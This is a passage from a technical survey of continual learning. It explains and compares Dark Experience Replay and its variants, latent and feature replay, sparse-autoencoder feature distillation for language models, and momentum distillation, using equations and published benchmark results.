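A frozen teacher requires a copy of the whole network and a signal that a task has ended, which a strict online stream does not give. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) removed both requirements by storing the teacher's outputs instead of the teacher. When an image enters the replay buffer, the learner also stores the logits the network has just computed for it. When the learner later replays the image, the loss penalises any difference between the stored logits and the current ones.

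### The losses and the training loop

Write $h(x)$ for the network's current logits on an image $x$, and $z$ for the logits stored with that image. For a batch $B$ drawn from the buffer, the loss of Dark Experience Replay (DER) is

$$L_{\text{DER}}=L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{(x,z)\in B}\lVert z-h(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the usual classification loss on the incoming images. DER doesn't use the labels of stored images. A variant called DER++ stores the labels too, and adds the cross-entropy on a second batch $B'$ from the buffer:

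$$L_{\text{DER++}}=L_{\text{DER}}+\frac{\beta}{|B'|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B'}L_{\text{ce}}(x,y).$$

Setting $\beta$ to zero gives DER, and setting $\alpha$ to zero gives plain replay. Buzzega and colleagues found that setting both weights to 0.5 worked reliably. They compare logits rather than probabilities because converting logits to probabilities discards information, such as their overall level.

One step of DER++ works as follows:

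1. Take the next incoming batch and draw two batches from the buffer.
2. Randomly crop and flip all the images.
3. Compute the logits of the incoming images and their classification loss.
4. Compute the logit penalty on one replayed batch and the classification loss on the other.
5. Update the weights once, using the sum of the three losses.
6. Apply reservoir sampling to the incoming images, and store each accepted image with its label and its logits from step 3.

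The buffer stores the original image with the logits the network produced for a cropped or flipped version of it. Each replay alters the image again, so the penalty also trains the network to give similar outputs for different versions of the same image.

No step of DER depends on where a task begins or ends. Learning without Forgetting needs the old network at the start of each task to compute old outputs on newly arrived images. DER needs old outputs only for images in the buffer, and it computed those when the images first arrived. Its targets therefore come from many states of the network, one for each time an image entered the buffer.

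The logits take little space when there are few classes. At four bytes per number, ten logits take 40 bytes, compared with 3,072 bytes for a CIFAR-10 image. With 100 classes, they take 400 bytes, or 13% of the size of the image. The logits for a buffer of 10,000 CIFAR-100 images take 4 megabytes, about as much as a copy of the slimmed-down ResNet-18 that Caccia and colleagues used. Storing logits therefore uses less memory than keeping a frozen teacher only if the buffer is small or the network is large. DER++ also replays a second batch, which made it use nearly 50% more computation than plain replay in Caccia and colleagues' experiments.

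### Results with many passes over each task

Buzzega and colleagues tested the method on Split CIFAR-10, which they call Sequential CIFAR-10, and on Tiny ImageNet, split into ten tasks of 20 classes. They trained a full-size ResNet-18 for 50 passes over each CIFAR-10 task and 100 over each Tiny ImageNet task. The table shows final class-incremental accuracy in per cent for buffers of 200, 500 and 5,120 images.

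| Method | CIFAR-10: 200 / 500 / 5,120 | Tiny ImageNet: 200 / 500 / 5,120 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 44.8 / 57.7 / 82.5 | 8.5 / 10.0 / 27.4 |
| iCaRL | 49.0 / 47.6 / 55.1 | 7.5 / 9.4 / 14.1 |
| DER | 61.9 / 70.5 / 83.8 | 11.9 / 17.8 / 36.7 |
| DER++ | 64.9 / 72.7 / 85.2 | 11.0 / 19.4 / 39.0 |

Training on all tasks together gave 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on Tiny ImageNet. From the smallest buffer to the largest, DER++'s lead over replay shrank from 20 points to 3 on CIFAR-10 but grew from 2.5 to 11.6 on Tiny ImageNet. The smallest buffer held an average of only one image per class on Tiny ImageNet, too few for any of the methods.

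The advantage nearly disappeared when the network was given the task each image belonged to. With 200 stored images on CIFAR-10, replay reached 91.2%, DER 91.4% and DER++ 91.9%. Buzzega and colleagues conclude that the stored logits help the network learn how classes from different tasks relate, which matters only if it has to choose among all the classes.

Buzzega and colleagues also tested how much information the buffer holds by training a new network from scratch on only its final contents. DER's buffer gave higher accuracy than plain replay's, especially when the buffer was small. With very small buffers, reservoir sampling weakened plain replay but not DER++. They conjecture that the stored logits may help with classes the buffer has missed, since the logits of other images still contain some information about those classes. Hinton and colleagues' student network learned to recognise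 3s in a similar way, without seeing any.

### Results with a single pass

Buzzega and colleagues chose many passes deliberately, arguing that after one pass over a hard dataset, it is difficult to tell forgetting from a failure to learn in the first place. Much of the benefit depends on this choice. In their own single-pass runs with 200 stored images on CIFAR-10, DER++ reached 41.9% and replay 37.6%, a lead of about 4 points instead of 20. On Tiny ImageNet, the lead was less than half a point at every buffer size. Even joint training reached only 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 19.4% on Tiny ImageNet when limited to one pass.

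A single pass does less harm when the data are easy. On a sequence of 20 tasks that each scramble the pixels of handwritten digits differently, the network learned well with one pass per task. With 200 stored images, DER++ reached 83.6% and replay 72.4%. But every task contains all ten digits, so the stored logits never lack information about a later class.

Caccia and colleagues ran DER++ with one pass and their smaller network. The table shows final accuracy in per cent. Their DER++ runs on CIFAR-10 used data augmentation, so the replay figures for that dataset also use it. For the other two datasets, each figure is the better result with or without augmentation.

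| Benchmark | Stored images | Replay | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 50 | 28.4 | 31.8 |
| Split CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 200 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| Split CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 1,000 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| Split CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 10,000 | 19.8 | 15.1 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet, 20 tasks | 10,000 | 18.2 | 12.9 |

On CIFAR-10, DER++ was about 3 points ahead of replay with augmentation when the buffer held 50 or 1,000 images, and level with it at 200. Its lead over replay without augmentation would be 12 to 14 points, but most of that comes from the augmentation. On the two longer streams, DER++ was about 5 points behind augmented replay. It was also about a point behind on the CIFAR-10 stream with blurred task boundaries, even though it doesn't need boundaries.

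Caccia and colleagues attribute the drop from the original results to the single pass and the narrower network. They also found that methods with distillation, including iCaRL, generally did better in their online experiments without it. The tuning may have added to the harm from distillation in DER++, because the lowest distillation weight they tried was 0.25, and they therefore couldn't reduce the penalty to almost nothing on the datasets where it hurt.

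More training on each batch seems to help. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues updated the network several times on each batch and tuned each method over 200 trials. On Split CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, DER++ reached 29.3% and replay 28.2%, but the difference was within the margins of error. On Split TinyImageNet, DER++ reached 22.9% and replay 21.2%, but linear probes on the features reached 31.5% for DER++ and 35.6% for replay. The stored logits improved the network's use of its features, even though the features themselves were worse.

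### Logits from a half-trained network

Stored logits stay fixed, even if the network later learns to classify the image much better. The worst time to record them is just after a task switch. In the earlier worked example, an image of a new class had logits of 4.00 and 1.00 for the two old classes, and 0.20 and 0.05 for the two new ones. If the image enters the buffer with these logits, DER will keep training the network to mistake it for the first old class.

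Buzzega and colleagues introduced the label term in DER++ partly to correct such targets. How far it can do so depends on the weights. Consider this image alone, and suppose that training could set its logits freely. The gradient of the two replay terms is zero when

$$h_k=z_k-\frac{\beta}{2\alpha}(p_k-y_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the current probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Since $p_k-y_k$ lies between −1 and 1, equal weights keep every logit within 0.5 of its stored value. In the example, the logits settle at about 3.57, 0.97, 0.68 and 0.04, and the network still chooses the old class. The details of the code matter here. If it averages the squared differences over ten classes instead of adding them up, the limit rises to 5, which is enough for the label to outweigh the stored logits.

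The number of passes determines how common such poor targets are. Reservoir sampling draws uniformly from everything the network has processed. If it counts repeated images each time, as the training loop implies, then only about 2% of a task's stored logits date from the first pass in a 50-pass run, compared with all of them in a single-pass run. Buzzega and colleagues found that recording logits in the middle of training did not hurt accuracy, and they credit it with making the network's confidence match its accuracy more closely. Their evidence comes mainly from runs with many passes, so it is weak evidence about logits recorded in the first few hundred updates.

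This also fits the pattern across datasets. DER++ improved on replay the most on the scrambled digits, which a network learns well in one pass, and did worse than replay on CIFAR-100, where even training on shuffled data gave only 19.8%. Learning without Forgetting did badly in single-pass training for the same reason.

### Logits for classes that came later

Boschini, Bonicelli and colleagues (2022) identified another problem in a follow-up from the same research group, *Class-Incremental Continual Learning into the eXtended DER-verse*. DER gives the network an output for every class from the start, including classes that have not yet appeared. When an image of a mouse enters the buffer, its stored logit for "shrew" may come from a network that had not yet been trained on shrews. That logit tends to be negative, because "shrew" has been a wrong answer for every image so far and the classification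 loss has only pushed it down. Replay then trains the network to keep reproducing the stored value even after shrews arrive.

Although a mouse is not a shrew, low target scores for "shrew" on images of mice also affect the scores for shrews, because the two animals look alike and have similar features. Suppose that the mouse has the feature vector (2, 0) and the shrew (2, 1). If the stored logit for "shrew" on the mouse is −2, the class vector for shrews needs a first coordinate of −1 to match it. The second coordinate must then be 5 to give the shrew a logit of 3. If the target on the mouse were 1, the class vector could be (0.5, 2). The outdated target thus forces a larger change in the class vector or in the features.

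Boschini and colleagues showed the problem on CIFAR-100 by training with the classes in their usual order and in reverse. A network trained on all the data together gave images of mice relatively high scores for both hamsters and shrews. In the usual order, where hamsters come before mice and shrews come after, DER++ learned only the resemblance to hamsters, and in the reverse order it learned only the resemblance to shrews. For this test they combined DER++ with the loss of ER-ACE, so that a bias towards recent classes would not obscure the effect.

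The result qualifies the earlier explanation for DER's success. Stored logits can preserve how a class relates to earlier classes and classes in the same task, but not how it relates to later ones. The number of uninformative logits also grows with the length of the stream. A stored image has an average of 4 logits for classes that came after its own task at the end of Split CIFAR-10, compared with 47.5 at the end of Split CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks. This may be another reason DER++ did worse on the longer stream.

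A frozen teacher has less trouble with later classes because each new snapshot has learned the classes of the latest task. But each snapshot also replaces the old scores, including any the network has partly forgotten, with newer ones.

### Updating the stored logits

The repair in extended DER, or X-DER, is to fill in the logits for new classes once the network has learned something about them, and to leave the older logits alone. Let $h_k$ be the current logit for a class $k$ of the current task on a stored image, $h_{\max}$ the largest of these logits, and $z_y$ the stored logit of the image's correct class. X-DER replaces the stored logit of class $k$ with

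$$z_k\leftarrow h_k\cdot\min\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{z_y}{h_{\max}},\,1\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is typically 0.75. The scaling is there because networks tend to overrate the classes they are currently learning. If the correct class has a stored logit of 8 and two new classes have current logits of 12 and 4, the factor is 0.5 and the new targets are 6 and 2. The correct class stays on top, and the target now records which new class the image resembles more.

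X-DER also leaves old classes out of the classification loss on incoming images, much as ER-ACE does, and trains the outputs for unseen classes to respond similarly to images of the same class. To isolate the effect of the updates, Boschini and colleagues ran X-DER without the updates. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with 50 passes over each task on CIFAR-100, 80 on miniImageNet and 70 on NTU-60, a set of human movements recorded as moving skeletons.

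| Benchmark | Stored examples | DER++ | X-DER without updates | X-DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 500 | 38.3 | 42.7 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 2,000 | 53.6 | 56.6 | 59.1 |
| miniImageNet, 20 tasks | 2,000 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| miniImageNet, 20 tasks | 5,000 | 30.4 | 31.4 | 31.7 |
| NTU-60, 6 tasks | 500 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 64.9 |

Updating the logits added about 7 points with 500 stored examples and between 0.3 and 2.6 with larger buffers. It did not always reduce forgetting. With 2,000 stored images on CIFAR-100, forgetting rose from 9.2 to 12.6 points even though final accuracy improved.

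Another test supports the explanation that the updates restore information about similar classes. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 broader categories, such as small mammals. Boschini and colleagues removed each image's highest logit and measured how often the remaining logits predicted the wrong category. With 500 stored images, the error was 0.67 for DER++, 0.64 for X-DER without updates and 0.57 for full X-DER.

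Unlike DER, X-DER needs task boundaries. It fills the buffer only at the end of each task, and it has to know which classes belong to the current one. The logits it stores therefore come from a network that has finished learning the task, so a comparison with DER++ reflects both the better timing of the stored logits and X-DER's other changes. A moving-average teacher can supply fresh targets without task boundaries, and adding one to DER++ improves its results on single-pass streams.

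The gain from X-DER also depends on the dataset. In *Prediction Error-based Classification for Class-Incremental Learning* (2023), X-DER beat DER++ 52.2% to 42.9% on CIFAR-10 and 22.9% to 16.8% on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, DER++ won 84.4% to 71.3%.

### DER++ as a baseline in recent work

Researchers still use DER++ as a baseline. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) presents it as an example of replay with stored outputs, alongside a method that stores feature vectors instead. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo, 2026) compares it on three short streams with methods built on pretrained models. DER++ trained on all the data of each task and came second of five methods on all three streams.

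On handwritten digits that arrived two classes at a time, with five stored images per class, DER++ reached an average accuracy of 74.9%, and the new method of Narayanan and colleagues reached 79.4%. The new method never updates its weights on the stream and classifies each image by comparing it with the stored examples. Forgetting was 27.3 points for DER++ and 7.2 for the new method. On two datasets where the classes stayed the same, DER++ was more accurate than the new method, with 91.8% against 78.9% on rotated digits and 77.7% against 74.9% on chest X-rays from four hospitals. InfLoRA, which adapts a large pretrained image network through small added weight matrices, scored highest on both, with 95.8% and 81.4%.

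## Storing features instead of outputs

Dark Experience Replay stores the logits that a network produced for an image. A learner can instead store a feature vector or the activations of a lower layer. It can store these in place of the image and feed them straight into the upper layers during replay. It can also store them with the image and use them as a target, so that when the network processes the image again, the loss penalises any difference between the new activations and the old ones.

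Once the lower layers have changed, an old activation is a poor input because the image it came from would no longer produce it. It can still be a good target, since the aim is to preserve the old features.

### Stored activations as inputs

*Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning* (Pellegrini, Graffieti and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to train networks on phones and robots, where replaying whole images takes too much computation. The method stores the activations of past images at one layer of a small pretrained image network, then feeds them back in at that layer. A typical training batch combined 21 new images with 107 stored activations, so the lower layers processed only the 21 images while the upper layers processed all 128 inputs.

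A stored activation becomes outdated when the layers below it change. Suppose images of cups produce the activation (2, 0), and the upper layers learn to label it "cup". If later training changes the lower layers so that cups produce (0, 2), replaying (2, 0) does not train the upper layers to label (0, 2) as "cup". Replaying the image avoids this problem because the image passes through the current lower layers. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) describes this as a way for replay to keep performance stable while features drift, since the upper layers can adjust to changes in the lower ones.

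Latent replay therefore has to slow or stop learning below the replay layer. Pellegrini and colleagues froze the lower weights after the first batch but let the normalisation statistics adapt. They tested the method on CORe50, split into 391 batches, most of which contained 300 frames from a short video of one object. They trained the network for four passes over each batch and kept 1,500 examples in the replay memory.

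| What replay stores | Numbers per example | Computation (% of image replay) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image | 49,152 | 100 | 77.3 |
| Activations of a middle layer (conv5_4) | 32,768 | 32 | 72.2 |
| Activations of a later layer (conv5_6) | 8,192 | 14 | 65.2 |
| The final feature vector | 1,024 | 0.03 | 59.8 |

The five-point drop in accuracy at the middle layer came mainly from stale activations. When Pellegrini and colleagues replayed images instead but still trained only the layers above that point, accuracy nearly matched that of full image replay. Freezing the lower weights had therefore reduced accuracy very little, while the changing normalisation statistics alone had made the stored activations noticeably less useful. Accuracy fell further when activations were stored closer to the output, because fewer layers could still learn.

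Latent replay always saves computation, but it can use more memory than storing images. An activation from the middle layer takes 131 kilobytes at four bytes per number, while the image takes 49 kilobytes at one byte per colour value. The paper's figure of 48 megabytes for 1,500 activations is based on one byte per number.

### REMIND: compressed features above frozen layers

Hayes, Kafle and colleagues (2019) combined latent replay with strong compression in *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They first trained a ResNet-18 offline on 100 ImageNet classes, then froze everything except the last two convolutional layers and the head. The network learned the other 900 classes in a single pass, one image at a time, with 50 replayed examples in each update. The stored activations cannot become outdated because the layers that produce them are frozen.

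The frozen part turns an image into a 7 by 7 grid with a vector of 512 numbers at each position. REMIND cuts each vector into 32 pieces of 16 numbers and replaces each piece with the nearest of 256 standard pieces, which it learned from the first 100 classes. The index of a standard piece fits in one byte, so a stored example takes

$$7\times7\times32=1{,}568\ \text{bytes},$$

while an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours takes 150,528 bytes, or 96 times as much. The 1.51 gigabytes that would hold 10,000 images can hold 959,665 compressed examples.

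The table shows the percentage of test images whose correct class was among the five that scored highest, averaged over the stages of learning. The methods that store images had the same 1.51 gigabytes of storage.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| iCaRL, single pass | 28.6 |
| LUCIR, single pass | 56.8 |
| Everything frozen except the classifier (SLDA) | 69.3 |
| REMIND | 78.7 |
| Offline training of REMIND's upper layers only | 85.5 |
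| Offline training of the whole network | 92.0 |

Freezing the lower layers lowered the offline result by 6.5 points. Compressing the features had little effect. On a scale where offline training of the whole network scores 1, REMIND scored 0.855 with compressed features and 0.868 with uncompressed ones. iCaRL and LUCIR did worse when Hayes and colleagues froze the same layers in them, so freezing does not explain REMIND's lead over the other methods.

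*Class Incremental Online Streaming Learning* (2021) objects that REMIND stores about a million past examples while iCaRL stores 10,000, and that any method could use the same compression. However, another method could use it only by also freezing the layers below the compressed features, and comparing methods at equal memory is reasonable. Still, REMIND's buffer could hold three quarters of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Halving the buffer barely changed performance, though even the smaller buffer holds a far larger share of the data than most online learners keep.

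Researchers have since applied latent replay to other problems. *Memory Efficient Continual Learning for Edge-Based Visual Anomaly Detection* (2025) replays compressed features above frozen layers on small devices, and *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) extends the method to image-generating networks.

### Translating old features into new ones

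Freezing is unnecessary if the learner can update its stored features. Iscen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Memory-Efficient Incremental Learning Through Feature Adaptation*, let the whole network keep learning, and after each task they trained a second, small network $\phi$ to translate old features into new ones. The training pairs come from the current task's images, which pass through both the old and the new feature extractor. For an image with features $f^{\text{old}}$ and $f^{\text{new}}$, the loss is

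$$L=\alpha\,\big[1-\cos\!\big(f^{\text{new}},\phi(f^{\text{old}})\big)\big]+L_{\text{ce}}\big(\phi(f^{\text{old}})\big),$$

where the second term is the classification loss that the network's current head gives the translated feature. The learner then applies $\phi$ to the stored features of old classes, whose images it no longer has, and trains a linear classifier on old and new features together.

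A feature vector of 512 numbers takes 2 kilobytes, while an image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 192. On ImageNet, split into ten tasks of 100 classes, storing 250 features per class took 488 megabytes and gave an average top-5 accuracy of 84.3%. An improved iCaRL with 20 stored images per class took 3,750 megabytes and reached 80.2%. But a version of LwF with the same improvements and no stored data reached 80.4%, so the stored features added about 4 points. On a subset of 100 classes, they added 2 points.

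The translation depends on drift being similar for old and new classes, because $\phi$ trains only on images of new classes. Iscen and colleagues found that feature distillation made the translated features more accurate because it left less drift to correct. But strong distillation lowered classification accuracy because the features separated the classes less well. They therefore used only a small distillation weight.

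The method is also hard to use on a single-pass stream. It needs a copy of the old feature extractor until the task ends, and training took 60 passes over each ImageNet task. Features from the first of ten tasks go through nine successive translations, so errors can accumulate. Other methods correct only the stored class means.

### Stored activations as targets: SAE-FD

*SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used stored activations as targets when fine-tuning language models. The models trained on one task at a time, with three to seven passes over each, rather than on a single-pass stream. An earlier method, *GeRe* (2025), held activations on general texts to one of three states (positive, negative or inactive) instead of exact values. SAE-FD compares activations more closely than GeRe does, but in the coordinates of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Filus and colleagues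 used to look for lost patterns. Each coordinate tends to stand for a single concept, and most are zero for any given input.

Zhang and colleagues trained one autoencoder per language model and then froze it. The autoencoder converts the 4,096 activations that the model's last layer produces for each token (a word or part of a word) into 32,768 coordinates. After each task, they stored 200 training texts with their activations. At each later training step, the current model processed a few of these texts again, and the autoencoder encoded both the stored and the new activations.

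Write $v$ for the old encoding of a token and $u$ for the new one, both taken before the autoencoder sets negative entries to zero. This lets the loss pass gradients to inactive coordinates too. If $A$ is the set of coordinates that were active in the old encoding, the direction and magnitude losses are

$$L_{\text{dir}}=1-\cos(u,v),\qquad L_{\text{mag}}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k\in A}(u_k-v_k)^2.$$

Each loss can be zero for a change that the other penalizes. Suppose the old encoding is (3, 4, 0). If it doubles to (6, 8, 0), the direction loss is zero but the magnitude loss is 12.5. If it becomes (3, 4, 5), the magnitude loss is zero because the third coordinate was inactive in the old encoding, but the direction loss is 0.29. Zhang and colleagues describe inactive coordinates as free for new tasks, but that is true only under the magnitude loss.

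The weight on the two losses adapts during training so that distillation contributes about 15% of the total loss. This weight is usually large at the start of a task, when the new task's loss is high, and falls as the model learns.

### What SAE-FD achieved on TRACE

TRACE is a fixed sequence of eight tasks with 5,000 training examples each. The tasks include judging the stance of Chinese texts, summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. The best-controlled comparison used Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, and gave every method the same number of passes.

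| Method | Average score just after each task (%) | Average score at the end (%) | Forgetting (points) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 53.7 | 40.2 | 15.4 | 1.00 |
| Replay of old texts | 53.1 | 49.7 | 3.8 | 1.12 |
| SAE-FD | 54.1 | 53.4 | 0.7 | 1.85 |

SAE-FD nearly eliminated forgetting without reducing how well the model learned each new task. Comparisons with published results are less reliable. On LLaMA-2, SAE-FD scored 52.7%. GORP, the best published competitor in its class, scored 50.4%, but with only one pass per task. On Vicuna, SEEKR scored higher than SAE-FD, at 55.8%, but forgot more. SEEKR replays old examples and updates all the model's weights, while SAE-FD trains only small added matrices.

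The ablations separate the parts of the method.

| Model | Version | Average score (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | Direction loss only | 51.3 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA-2 | Magnitude loss only | 52.6 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-2 | Both, fixed weight | 51.4 | 2.38 |
| LLaMA-2 | Both, adaptive weight | 52.7 | 0.46 |
| Vicuna | Squared distance between raw activations | 51.3 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna | SAE-FD | 53.5 | 0.69 |
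| Mistral | Squared distance between raw activations | 56.8 | 3.33 |
| Mistral | SAE-FD | 57.1 | 1.47 |

The adaptive weight reduced forgetting far more than combining the two losses did. The evidence that sparse coordinates help is weaker. Matching raw activations already prevented most of the forgetting, and SAE-FD's average score on Mistral was only 0.3 points higher. SAE-FD scored 57.8% on Mistral in the main results, which differs from its score in this comparison by more than 0.3 points. The raw version also lacks a direction loss, so the coordinates are not the only difference between the two methods.

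Storing features as targets adds to the memory that replay needs. The activations for 200 texts of roughly 500 tokens each take about 0.8 gigabytes per task, while the texts take less than a megabyte.

### Later tests of sparse coordinates

Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, reran SAE-FD on newer models with three random seeds. They also proposed a looser loss that gives each coordinate a tolerance. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $i$ in the stored data, its penalty is

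$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\max\big(0,\,|u_i-v_i|-\sigma_i\big)^2,$$

so small changes cost nothing. A further term encourages change in the coordinates that the current task uses. The table gives average final scores in per cent. MedCL is a sequence of ten biomedical tasks, and O-LoRA is a method that adds separate weights for every task.

| Method | TRACE, Gemma-2 | TRACE, Llama-3.1 | MedCL, Gemma-2 |
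|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.9 | 55.6 | 48.2 |
| SAE-FD | 56.5 | 59.7 | 51.9 |
| Looser loss | 55.9 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| O-LoRA | 62.7 | 60.2 | 50.9 |

SAE-FD again beat plain fine-tuning on TRACE, but only by a little on MedCL, where the looser loss did much better. The tolerance may not explain all of that gain, because Ning and colleagues also added the term for the current task and tuned their own method on TRACE while running SAE-FD with its original settings. In their measurements, a training step took 3.8 times as long with SAE-FD as with plain fine-tuning, and 1.3 times as long with the looser loss.

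*Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Faber, Filus and Pawela, 2026) tests the coordinates more directly, in class-incremental image classification. The method stores old feature vectors and, for each image, penalises changes only along the few directions to which a sparse autoencoder is most sensitive. The paper compares these with the same number of directions from other sources: random ones, those along which the features vary most, and those that the classifier uses. The table shows final accuracy in per cent with a pretrained network.

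| Protected directions | Birds (CUB-200), 16 directions | ImageNet-R, 16 directions | CIFAR-100, 8 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.7 | 61.1 | 71.7 |
| Greatest variation | 71.6 | 61.4 | 75.0 |
| Classifier | 67.3 | 56.7 | 77.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.6 | 61.4 | 76.1 |

The autoencoder's directions worked well on all three datasets, but they were clearly better than random ones only on CIFAR-100 and, by a smaller margin, on the bird dataset. On ImageNet-R (artistic renderings of ImageNet classes), random directions did almost as well. Protecting more directions improved accuracy, which rose on CIFAR-100 from 75.6% with 4 directions to 79.5% with 64.

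With pretrained networks, the full method beat ordinary replay, DER++ and ER-ACE on all three datasets, although it also kept a copy of the buffer from every task. With a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, it reached 28.5%, compared with 36.3% for DER++ and 32.2% for ER-ACE. Faber and colleagues caution that the two sets of experiments also used different architectures, so pretraining may not fully explain the difference.

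## A teacher that moves: momentum distillation on a single-pass stream

In momentum distillation, the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's weights, so the teacher keeps changing and follows the student with a delay. Stored outputs and features, by contrast, don't change after the network records them, and a snapshot teacher is frozen at the end of a task.

### Why saved teachers suit a stream badly

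In *Rethinking Momentum Knowledge Distillation in Online Continual Learning*, Michel, Wang and colleagues (2024) name three obstacles to using snapshot teachers on a stream. After one pass over a task, the network may be undertrained and therefore a poor teacher. Methods that save one teacher per task need more memory as the stream goes on, while a single teacher has to retain knowledge from every earlier task. And when tasks blend into one another, there is no clear point at which to save a copy.

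The undertraining can be severe. Michel and colleagues trained GSA, a replay method that adjusts its loss to separate classes from different tasks, on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. Accuracy on the first task was 81.8% after 20 passes and 61.0% after one. It also varied with which task came first, from 51.6% for a hard task to 72.1% for an easy one.

They then tested how much the quality of a snapshot teacher matters, using plain replay on CIFAR-100 split into two tasks, with 5,000 stored images. The weak teacher was the network after one pass over the first task, and the better one had trained on it for five.

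| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 49.0 | 4.6 |
| Replay with the weak teacher | 50.7 | 4.3 |
| Replay with the better teacher | 54.6 | 3.3 |

The gain of 1.7 points from the weak teacher is well within the spread between runs. The gain of 5.6 points from the better teacher is more convincing, though its size is uncertain because there were only five runs and they varied so much. An online learner could not have trained the better teacher, because doing so took four extra passes over the data.

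A fixed teacher also limits improvement on old tasks, since the loss penalises the student's outputs for differing from the teacher's even when they are better. This matters more on a stream, because the network has rarely finished learning a task when the next one begins.

### How the running average works

Write $\theta_t$ for the student's weights after update $t$ and $\bar\theta_t$ for the teacher's. After each update, the teacher moves a small step towards the student:

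$$\bar\theta_t=\alpha\,\theta_t+(1-\alpha)\,\bar\theta_{t-1}.$$

Michel and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01, so each update moves the teacher's weights 1% of the way toward the student's current weights. The learner needs only one extra copy of the network and no signal that a task has ended.

The loss acts on logits and uses two views of each image: the original $x$ and a randomly altered version $\hat x$. The student sees only the altered version, but it has to match the teacher's outputs on both:

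$$L=L_{\text{ce}}(\hat x)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,q(\hat x)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat x)\,\Vert\,q(\hat x)\big).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, softened with a temperature of 4. The loss applies to the whole training batch of 10 incoming images and up to 64 replayed ones. When training ends, the method averages the student's and teacher's weights and uses the result for testing.

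The best distillation weight depends on the averaging rate. A fast teacher stays close to the student, so the divergence between them is small and needs a larger weight to have any effect. Michel and colleagues fitted the relation

$$\lambda=4.5\log_{10}\alpha+14.5,$$

which gives 5.5 for a rate of 0.01 and 1.0 for a rate of 0.001.

The next table shows the effect of each part of the method on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. It gives final accuracy in per cent for three buffer sizes. The second row comes from an earlier method that keeps a running average of the weights for testing but does not distil from it.

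| Version | 1,000 images | 2,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 23.0 | 31.6 | 38.1 |
| Replay, running average used only for testing | 30.0 | 37.9 | 46.8 |
| Distillation with one view, student | 34.8 | 41.8 | 47.9 |
| Distillation with two views, student | 37.7 | 44.7 | 51.2 |
| Distillation with two views, teacher | 37.2 | 43.0 | 49.4 |
| Distillation with two views, average of both | 38.5 | 45.2 | 52.1 |

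Distillation with a single view raises the student's accuracy by about 10 to 12 points. The second view adds about 3 points, and the final averaging adds less than 1. Averaging the weights without any distillation raises accuracy by 6 to 9 points, but the distilled student is more accurate even though its own weights are not averaged.

### How long the teacher remembers

After $n$ further updates, an earlier state of the teacher keeps a share of $(1-\alpha)^n$ in the current one. With a rate of 0.01, the share falls to half after

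$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99}\approx 69$$

updates. A CIFAR-100 task has 5,000 images, which arrive 10 at a time, so it lasts 500 updates. When the next task ends, the teacher from the end of the last one has a share of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. After two tasks the share is below 0.005%.

| Averaging rate | Half-life in updates | Share left after one task of 500 updates | Distillation weight from the fitted relation |
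|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | practically none | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.7% | 5.5 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 61% | 1.0 |

At the rate Michel and colleagues used, the teacher is therefore a smoothed version of the recent student and doesn't separately preserve what the student learned on old tasks. It can recognise old classes only if the student has kept recognising them over the past few hundred updates. The student depends on replay to do this, and each update includes more than six times as many replayed images as new ones.

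What the teacher adds is resistance to fast change. If the student's weights moved by the same amount $v$ at every update, the teacher would settle at a distance of

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,v=99\,v$$

behind it. Doubling the speed doubles the gap, and a larger gap usually means a larger distillation loss. If the student stops moving, the teacher catches up and the resistance disappears. A snapshot teacher, by contrast, resists distance from a fixed point however slowly the student got there.

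This suits the task switch, where change is fastest. In the experiment by Caccia and colleagues, ordinary replay had pulled the old class vectors far from their features by the 100th update. At that point, the state before the switch would still make up 37% of the averaged weights in a teacher with a rate of 0.01. The protection fades over the next few hundred updates, while replay continues to correct the student. Michel and colleagues found that slower teachers did better on old tasks and faster ones on new tasks. But they also report that a wide range of rates works if the distillation weight follows the fitted relation, which suggests that the benefit does not require a long memory.

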